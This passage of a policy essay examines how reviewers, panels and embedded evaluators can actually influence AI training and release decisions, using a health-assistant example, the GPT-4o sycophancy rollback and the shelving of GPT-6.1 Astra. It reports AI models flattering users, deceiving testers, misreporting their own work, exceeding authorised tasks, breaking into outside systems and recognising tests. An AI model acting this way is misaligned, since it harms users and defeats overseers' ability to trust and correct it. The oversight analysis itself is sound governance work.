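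After some discussion, one of the patients proposes that the assistant should first suggest paracetamol, then ask the same questions before mentioning ibuprofen. Ten clinicians and seven patients support this version. The two clinicians who oppose it worry about users with liver disease. The table shows the result for each version under five rules. Group-aware consensus uses the cutoff from Collective Constitutional AI, and the other four rules use a simple majority.

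| Rule | Questions before any advice | Paracetamol first, then questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 20 | 0.65, accepted | 0.85, accepted |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.58, accepted | 0.85, accepted |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.23, rejected | 0.73, accepted |
| Clinicians decide | 0.92, accepted | 0.83, accepted |
| Patients decide | 0.25, rejected | 0.88, accepted |

The result of a simple majority vote depends on whom the company invited. If the panel had been 5 clinicians and 15 patients, and each group had voted in the same proportions as before, only about 42 per cent would have supported the original criterion. Group-aware consensus avoids this problem, but if the panel only rejected the criterion and didn't replace it, the rubric might give the assistant no credit for asking about kidneys, which neither group wants.

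The panel had time to discuss the wording and find the second version, which does well under every rule. A vote on the original wording alone would not have produced it, nor would a survey in which people ranked four ready-made answers. Discussion won't always produce such a compromise, so the company needs a rule for when it doesn't.

The clinicians and patients disagree on three questions that are best considered separately. Clinicians are the best judges of how often ibuprofen harms people who take lisinopril. The company can run a trial to measure whether users give up when the assistant asks questions. The third question is how much frustration is worth accepting to prevent one kidney injury, and patients have a strong claim to a say in it because they bear the consequences. A sensible rule would let the clinicians veto criteria that reward dangerous advice and give both groups a vote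 on the rest. If they were still deadlocked after, say, two weeks, a named person at the company would decide and explain why in writing.

The company should also check which patients voted each way. Suppose the two who supported the original criterion are the only ones with kidney disease. They face most of the danger, while the six who outvoted them face most of the inconvenience. Treating all eight as one group would hide this, so the company should recruit more patients with kidney disease and report their votes separately.

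## When a role has real influence on a decision

A role has influence to the extent that decisions differ from what they would have been without it. After a year, the health company reports that its pharmacist raised 40 objections and that it changed something after 30 of them. The company might have made some of those changes anyway, so the figure of 30 may overstate the pharmacist's influence.

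### Counting the decisions that changed

Suppose the post-training lead's planning notes show that he had already scheduled 24 of the 30 changes before he read her comments. Her objections then altered six decisions:

(30 − 24) / 40 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

The company's own figures suggest 75 per cent. The better count requires the lead to file a dated version of each decision before he sees her comments. If he relies on memory, he may believe he had already thought of everything, or he may give her too much credit because the company wants to look open to advice.

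The company could run an experiment instead of relying on his notes. It could take 80 draft instructions, send a random 40 to the pharmacist, and have the lead revise all 80. If he changes 30 of the drafts she reviewed and 24 of the others, the difference is again 15 percentage points. But with so few drafts, luck could easily produce a difference of that size. The company would need about 150 drafts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference that large. The lead might also apply her advice to the drafts she never saw, which would make her influence look smaller than it was. For most companies, dated drafts are more practical.

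Neither method shows whether the changes were improvements. Five of the six might concern punctuation, while the sixth keeps the question about kidney disease.

### Why a veto may never be used

Vetoes are harder to count, because people may change their plans to avoid one. Suppose the lead wants to drop the kidney question because users prefer shorter answers. Dropping it is worth $20,000 to his project, but a veto would cost him $60,000 in delays. If *p* is the chance that the pharmacist notices and blocks the change, his expected gain is

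20,000 × (1 − *p*) − 60,000 × *p* = 20,000 − 80,000*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 25 per cent. The table shows what happens if he has 40 such opportunities in a year.

| Chance that she blocks a bad draft | Bad drafts he submits | Vetoes | Bad drafts that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 per cent | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 20 per cent | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

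She may use no vetoes because she never notices problems, or because the lead expects her to notice so many that he doesn't propose anything she would veto. The earlier count is uncertain for the same reason. He may have planned some of the 24 "already planned" changes because he knew she would object, in which case 15 per cent is too low.

The company could compare drafts from before and after she gained veto power. It could also occasionally have someone outside the team put a known fault into a draft. If she misses the fault or lets it pass, a year without vetoes is not reassuring.

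### GPT-4o, April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an unusually clear case because OpenAI published an account of the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

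The testers who thought the model felt slightly off, despite its good test results, were experienced model designers doing what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

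OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but decided to launch it because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

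Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

By the comparison test, the testers had no influence on the launch, because OpenAI discussed their doubts but released the same update it would have released without them.

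They had only parts of a formal role. They saw the model before its release, but only after OpenAI had chosen the rewards that caused the trouble. They could talk to it freely, though OpenAI does not say whether they knew about the new reward. They could comment but not stop the launch, and OpenAI describes no duty to answer them. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress.

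OpenAI later promised to let qualitative findings about deception, reliability and personality block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. This made behaviour a formal subject of review and gave testers' impressions more weight, but it did not give testers a veto. The promise does not specify how many testers have to object, who weighs their objections or whether they receive an answer.

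At first there was little public evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its corrections and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had authorised the April release and what results the update had needed to achieve before release. Better evidence came more than a year later, when OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour.

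### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

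Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra had a downside, because the model was better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* links the improvement to less of what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before the work is done. But the same persistence could lead the model to use outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off.

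The decision fits the promise OpenAI made in 2025. The company had previously measured deception mainly to track progress, but now evidence of deception helped to stop a release. Because OpenAI's own tests found the problems this time, the decision doesn't show whether the company would keep the harder part of its promise, which was to act on testers' impressions when the measurements look good.

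Published coverage also doesn't show who made the decision. Jain explained it to journalists but may not have made it, and the coverage attributes it to OpenAI as a whole. It doesn't show whether any reviewer had the right to block the release, whether the model missed a fixed threshold or somebody made a judgment, or whether anyone argued for launching it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a human reviewer changed the outcome.

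The timing of the decision suggests a rival explanation. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* places it amid a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian health statistics site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also joined calls that month for slower development. The public evidence doesn't show whether the company would have shelved a model with the same test results in a quieter month.

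OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims about better documents and greater efficiency, but gives no figures for deception or staying within scope. Publishing those figures for all three versions of Astra would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI fixed anything during the delay.

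### Conditions for influence

For an objection to change a decision, a reviewer has to notice the fault, report it, do so in time, and persuade or compel somebody to act. Suppose the pharmacist notices 60 per cent of faults and reports 90 per cent of those. Of her reports, 80 per cent arrive in time, and the lead acts on half of these. The share of faults she gets corrected is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent.

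If she had a veto and always used it, the last number would rise to 1 and the share of faults corrected to 43 per cent. But if only 20 per cent of her reports arrived in time, that share would be 11 per cent even with the veto.

Researchers who study the oversight of running systems have drawn up a similar list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four things that Sterz and colleagues propose an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (they are not exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. An upstream reviewer usually needs more, because she depends on other people to carry out her recommendations. Five conditions follow.

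A role has more influence when the person is involved early. By the time testers tried GPT-4o, withholding it meant setting aside finished work. Someone who had questioned the thumbs-up reward before training would have been asking for a much easier change. But one early review is rarely enough. In the projects that Suksakul and colleagues studied, requirements kept changing as engineers, product staff and compliance staff negotiated. The pharmacist therefore needs to see the instructions again whenever somebody revises them.

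**Access to data and results.** A reviewer needs to know what has changed as well as how the model behaves. If the testers had known that a new reward favoured answers users liked, some of them might have recognised the behaviour that seemed "slightly off" as flattery. The pharmacist should likewise see the old and new instructions side by side, with sample answers produced under each.

Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often began by checking every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and concerned a system already in use, but any reviewer who must check many samples in a limited time will have little time for each. According to a Financial Times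 report cited by Georgetown Law, OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by 10 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o rollout began. This doesn't show that the people doing vibe checks were rushed.

A company that wants careful review has to pay for the hours it takes. If a pharmacist's contract covers two hours a month and the documents take ten to read, she will skim them or work the extra hours unpaid.

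**Protection from retaliation.** The pharmacist may also keep quiet if the post-training lead decides whether to renew her contract, as annotators do when they could lose their work over one complaint. If she kept 20 further objections to herself, her influence would be 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, but the company's records would still show 15 per cent. A fixed term that the lead can't end would help, as would a rule letting her send objections to someone else.

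**Written reasons for any override.** Suppose the lead rejects her kidney question and writes, "Users prefer shorter answers." She can reply that the users he asked didn't know about the risk. If he writes that 40 per cent of users in a trial gave up when the assistant asked the question, she can check that finding and may change her mind. OpenAI published its reason for overriding its testers only after the launch had gone wrong. If someone had written that reason down before the launch, a colleague might have asked whether people who enjoy flattery would report it as a fault. Written reasons don't guarantee influence, since executives can overrule even a formal board, but they let others see who prevailed and why.

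### Could the role make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask of them. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security, legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

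Green writes about people who supervise algorithms in use, such as officials who see a risk score before making a decision. Part of his argument applies less to upstream review. The pharmacist can spend a week on the instructions and ask for more samples, rather than having to catch a wrong answer in the few seconds before a patient reads it.

His point about legitimacy still applies fully, though. The company could advertise that "pharmacists reviewed our assistant" after ignoring everything the pharmacist wrote. OpenAI seems to have been wrongly reassured by its own reviewers, without meaning to mislead anyone. It counted expert reviews among what it had thought were "all the right ingredients", and it still missed the problem.

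The five conditions answer only some of this criticism. Written reasons would expose a company that ignored its reviewer, if someone outside the company could read them. But a company could meet all five conditions and still build something that should not exist. Perhaps no assistant should advise people on blood thinners without a clinician present. If the pharmacist's role covers only the wording of the instructions, she can improve them every month while her name reassures the public about the product as a whole.

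Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. The health company could adopt a modest version of this by letting the pharmacist object to the assistant's purpose as well as its wording, and by publishing the number of decisions she changed wherever it advertises her involvement. A statement such as "Our pharmacist raised 40 objections and changed six decisions" would tell patients much more about her influence than a photograph of her, though it would be less reassuring.

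### When a veto blocks a good change

Giving a reviewer more influence can make decisions worse, because reviewers can be wrong. Suppose the lead proposes 100 changes in a year, of which 90 are good and 10 are harmful. If the pharmacist blocks 70 per cent of the harmful changes and 10 per cent of the good ones, she stops seven harmful changes and nine good ones. Her veto is worthwhile only if a harmful change does more than about 1.3 times (9/7) as much harm as a good change does good.

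This is also why the GPT-4o case can mislead in hindsight. The testers' unease looks wise because this update failed, but OpenAI has not said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. If the testers had felt uneasy about every update, blocking each launch would have prevented one bad week but also held back several improvements.

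The company could pause a change when one reviewer objects and block it only if a second reviewer also objects. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and judges independently, the two would block 4.9 harmful changes on average and only 0.9 good ones. In practice, two pharmacists with the same training will miss some of the same harmful changes and object to some of the same good ones, so the real figures would be closer to those for one reviewer.

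Requiring a second opinion also lets through two more harmful changes a year. If a harmful change does *k* times as much damage as a good change does good, the net benefit is 7*k* − 9 with a single veto and 4.9*k* − 0.9 when both reviewers have to object. The single veto is better when *k* is above about 3.9. For a change that makes the assistant stop asking about kidneys, *k* is probably well above that, so one pharmacist should be able to block it. Before blocking a change in tone, the company would do better to wait for the second opinion.

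## Bodies and procedures that could hold the power

A company that dislikes its pharmacist's objections can replace her when her contract ends. A standing body with its own members, money and rules is harder to replace, and several fields have relied on such bodies for decades. The table compares five of them with two boards that technology companies set up.

| Body | Who appoints and pays | What members see | What they can stop | Who can overrule them | What the public sees |
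|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee (US) | Usually the research institution | The study plan and later changes to it | A study, before or after it starts | Nobody at the institution can approve a study they reject | Very little |
| Data and safety monitoring board | The trial's sponsor | Results for each treatment group during the trial | Nothing directly, but they can recommend stopping | The sponsor | Usually the outcome, once the trial ends |
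| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The university | Research proposals | Grant money, until researchers complete the review | The university, which made the rule | Overall findings |
| Works council (Germany) | Employees elect it, the employer pays | Information it needs for its duties | Some workplace measures, such as monitoring software | A conciliation board or a court | Little outside the company |
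| Data cooperative | Members elect its leaders, funding varies | Requests to use members' data | Use of the data it controls | Its members | Depends on its rules |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | Nothing | Axon's managers | Its reports |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that Meta funds pays the members | Case files and Meta's answers | Meta's decision on a particular post or account | Nobody, unless obeying would break the law | Rulings, advice and Meta's replies |

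### Committees in medicine and research

In the United States, federal rules require a research ethics committee to approve many government-funded studies on people before they begin. Each committee has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review a study in which they have a conflicting interest.

Managers at the institution can cancel a study that the committee has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. Under the same rule, an executive at the health company could drop a change to the medication rubric that reviewers had accepted, but could not adopt one they had rejected. Researchers also need approval before they change a study that is already running, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants.

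But these committees would miss much of what matters in AI development. *ESR* (2021), a paper on Stanford's review, points out that they evaluate harm to the people in a study rather than to society. A committee might protect annotators who read distressing posts for a research project, but its remit would not cover the patients who later use the assistant.

An approval can also become outdated when someone finds a new use for the data. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, describe developers who train general models of brain activity on recordings that hospitals and researchers made decades ago under strict rules. Some developers combine these recordings with data from commercial devices, for purposes that the committees that approved the original work may have had no reason to consider. Any approval of a training dataset should therefore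 name the dataset's purpose and lapse when that purpose changes.

A data and safety monitoring board monitors a clinical trial. Its doctors and statisticians take no part in running the trial, but they can see how each treatment group is doing, which the people running it usually cannot. In a large American trial of hormone therapy, 16,608 women took either hormones or a placebo. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the board recommended stopping because breast cancers had crossed a limit agreed in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The researchers had planned to continue for about three more years.

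Boards agree on such limits beforehand because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect, researchers who check the results once usually accept a 5 per cent risk of wrongly reporting one. If they check five times as the data accumulate, applying the same standard each time, the risk rises to about 14 per cent.

A similar group could follow the health assistant's training and test saved versions on hidden questions. It could agree with the company beforehand to recommend a pause if the assistant asks about kidneys in fewer than 70 of 100 relevant conversations. The training team couldn't tailor the model to the hidden questions, and nobody could decide afterwards that 62 was close enough. The company could still reject the recommendation, as a trial's sponsor can. But a sponsor would have to defend that choice to ethics committees and drug regulators, and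 the company may face no such pressure.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, when researchers apply for funding. A panel works with applicants on possible harms to society, and a major AI funding programme at the university withholds grants until they have completed the review. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, dual use and representation in data. In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

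Those are the researchers' impressions, and people who want another grant may avoid criticizing the panel. Still, reviewing plans early is attractive. The health company could withhold computing time from a training run until the team had completed a review of its data and rubrics. This would guarantee a discussion before the expensive work starts, but not that the team would follow the advice.

### Works councils and data cooperatives

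Employees of a German company can elect a works council to represent them. The employer pays the council's costs and can't easily dismiss its members. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that monitors staff. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021 the law has made it easier for councils to hire an expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess an AI system.

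Through a works council, annotators could choose their own representative, who could complain about an instruction without risking her job and could pay a pharmacist to check whether the instruction was dangerous. But a works council's strongest rights concern working conditions, so it might block a tool that times every label and still have no say over what "harmful" means. Annotators who work for an outside platform would usually be unable to vote for the AI company's council.

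In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, for the benefit of the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, those people are members and usually have one vote each. Both get their power from controlling access to data the developer wants. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) proposes shared ownership based on the data that people or communities provide for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset).

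Suppose members of the patients' forum form a cooperative that controls 50,000 conversations. It could license them for training on condition that its members help write the annotation guidelines. The company might refuse and use synthetic conversations instead, so the cooperative's power depends on how good the substitute is. The cooperative should settle its conditions before training, while it can still withhold the conversations. Developers can collect most web text without asking a cooperative, so they don't need to bargain for it.

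### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was unreliable, and Axon agreed. Axon may have lost little by agreeing, since a camera that misidentifies people would have been hard to defend.

In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, on 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings.

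The board had rejected a narrow trial for police and now faced a much more ambitious plan for schools. Within days Smith paused the project, and nine board members, a majority, resigned. They said they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner.

The vote did not prevent the announcement, because Axon had no obligation to follow it or even to wait. The threat of a public resignation may have done more to stop the drones, but members who resign can't influence the next product. A rule that kept a rejected proposal on hold for a fixed period would have helped. It would also have needed to cover wider versions of the proposal, or Axon could have argued that school drones were a new subject.

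### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board much stronger protection. In 2019 the company committed $130 million to a trust that funds the board, so Meta can't simply stop paying members after an unwelcome ruling. The company chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other early members. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide a case.

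Users who disagree with Meta about a post can appeal to the board, which chooses the cases it hears. The board received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions that year. Meta has to carry out a ruling on a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may reject but has to respond to publicly within 60 days.

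In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech that he streamed on Facebook. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, because the order was binding, but declined to follow the recommendation, which was not.

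Meta has sometimes acted on its Oversight Board's advice. In December 2022 the board made 32 recommendations on cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them in full or in part. But in January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The board had no power to stop these changes, which affected far more posts than any single ruling. It later criticised Meta for making them hastily and departing from its regular procedure.

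The health company would reproduce this arrangement if it let the pharmacist overturn labels on individual forum posts but only advise on the labeling instructions. She might correct 50 labels in a month while a faulty instruction produced another 5,000 wrong ones. Meta's duty to reply publicly within a fixed time is worth copying, but any binding power over upstream decisions should apply to the general rule.

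### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months but belong to another organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

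The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies worried about trade secrets.

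On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees get company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Two other tiers offer less access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish.

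METR doesn't need that approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, says Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish its findings.

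OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce comes closest to reviewing an upstream decision, because its findings could change the tests OpenAI uses for later models.

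*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can use what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so and explain how that limits their conclusions.

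Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the assessors have less than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessment team and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

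Time on site also matters. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Four months on site should allow much more human reading.

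None of these reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Evaluators do publish criticism, however, and may influence a developer that wants to avoid it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about risk.

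Some of this work predates the new agreements. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review in 2025. Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. It is too early to judge the assessments that OpenAI commissioned in November.

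### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, similar to a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

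The health company could write a small safety case before using its medication rubric as a reward. The company might argue that training won't teach the assistant to stop asking about kidneys, because the rubric rewards the question, the LLM judge detects it reliably, and a test halfway through the run would reveal any decline. It would attach evidence for each reason, such as the judge's marks on 500 answers that pharmacists had already scored.

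If the argument needs all three steps, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has an 86 per cent chance of being sound (0.95³). A reviewer can improve those odds by challenging the weakest step. Requiring a safety case also changes the default, because training waits until somebody has made the argument and somebody else has accepted it, whereas under a veto it continues until a reviewer objects.

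*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. They would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Those in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

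These reviewers would have more power than the embedded evaluators because they could stop training. But all of them would work for OpenAI, and some would be responsible for the run they were reviewing. Performance reviews might encourage them to care about safety, but promotions and product deadlines could have the opposite effect.

The guidelines would also give data reviewers a role. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggests cleaning training datasets with both AI agents and manual review. It also wants developers to set thresholds for blocking models that recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not give anyone a say in how pretraining data is filtered.

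OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, from research to staff use and then to public release. Decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows for decisions that neither body examines.

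Anthropic has also delayed training, but without giving a reviewer the power to require a delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the postponement. Reviewers could use the 14 days to examine the new model if Anthropic gave them a role.

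### A charter for the health company

The health company could combine several of these features in a charter for a panel of five. Two members would come from a pharmacists' professional body and one from a patients' group. The annotators would elect the fourth, and the company would choose the fifth. The charter is an illustration, and its numbers are only a starting point:

1. Before changing the training data, annotation guidelines or tests for medical questions, the company sends the panel the old and new versions, its reasons and sample results.
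2. The panel has two working days to choose which changes to review. The others can go ahead.
3. Within ten working days of the notice, the panel accepts the change or objects to it in writing. If it does neither, the company can proceed.
4. Only the chief medical officer can override an objection. She has to record her reasons, and the change stays on hold until she does.
5. Every three months the company publishes the number of notices, objections and overrides, with the reasons for each override.
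6. Members serve one term of three years, and the company pays their fees into a separate account at the start. It can remove a member only for misconduct.
7. The company can change or end the charter only after giving six months' public notice.

Suppose the post-training lead wants to cut the kidney item in the ibuprofen rubric from 5 points to 1. His notice includes 100 sample conversations under each version. The assistant asks about kidneys in 88 conversations with the old weights and 61 with the new ones. The panel objects. The chief medical officer can tell the lead to keep the old weights, or she can override the panel and sign her reason for doing so. If she does nothing, the kidney item stays at 5 points.

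The panel chooses what to review because the lead might otherwise describe this change as a minor adjustment to the weights. If the company makes 200 changes a year and the panel reviews 40, with each of its five members spending three hours per review, the work takes 600 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that costs $60,000.

Under the charter, the panel can delay a change and has a right to an answer, but it has no final veto. The company could delete the override and adopt the ethics committees' one-way rule for a short list of changes, such as removing a question that protects users from serious harm.

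An urgent fix would break the charter as it stands, so the charter needs an exception like the one for medical research. If the assistant started telling parents to give their children ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the company could then correct the dose at once and notify the panel by the next working day. Returning to a version that the panel has already accepted should need no review, since OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode by restoring an earlier model.

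An urgent fix should stay in place unless the panel objects. If it expired after two weeks without the panel's approval, the tenfold dose would come back whenever the panel failed to meet. If the panel does object, the company should replace the fix with something better instead of restoring the fault. To discourage abuse, the company should publish the number of changes it called urgent. If that is 16 out of 40 in one quarter, somebody should ask why. Pretraining should never qualify as urgent, because a run takes weeks, which is too long for an urgent fix.

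Trade secrets are more difficult. If the company has bought a quality filter whose workings the supplier keeps secret, the panel can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine what the filter keeps and discards, and publish its findings, for example that the filter threw away 12 of 300 pages it should have kept. Such a finding is useful to patients and doesn't reveal how the filter works.

The panel's finding about a data mixture may itself be confidential. If the panel objects that medical text makes up only 0.4 per cent of the training data, a competitor learns something from the number. Reuters' sources describe the same overlap between valuable and risk-relevant information. The charter could define the protected categories in advance, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, and let the panel publish a range such as "under 1 per cent". If the company removes more than that, the panel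 should be free to say how this affects its conclusion, as Apollo can. None of this should limit what the panel sees before it gives its opinion.

The charter is weakest against a captured reviewer, one who has come to depend on the company or share its interests. Suppose one of the pharmacists hopes to become a paid consultant to the company after her term. Paying her fees in advance doesn't remove this incentive, because the reward she wants comes later. The charter should bar members from other business with the company during their term and for two years afterwards.

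Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator raises a similar concern on a much larger scale. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The shared business gives outsiders good reason to doubt a favourable report, though it doesn't prove that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic.

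A lack of objections won't reveal capture, just as an unused veto won't, so the professional body should plant known faults here too. It could add ten faulty proposals over the year, without telling the panel or the post-training lead, and withdraw them before they took effect. If the panel normally catches 60 per cent of such faults, it would catch two or fewer of the ten only about 1 per cent of the time. Some of the faults should be expensive for the company to correct, because a captured reviewer can look diligent by objecting to faults that are cheap to correct.

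Any panel that serves one company depends on that company for continued funding. Huang and Siddarth propose that a consortium pay for monitoring and auditing organisations instead. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a larger version proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. AI developers would fund a standards body with a mostly independent board and submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

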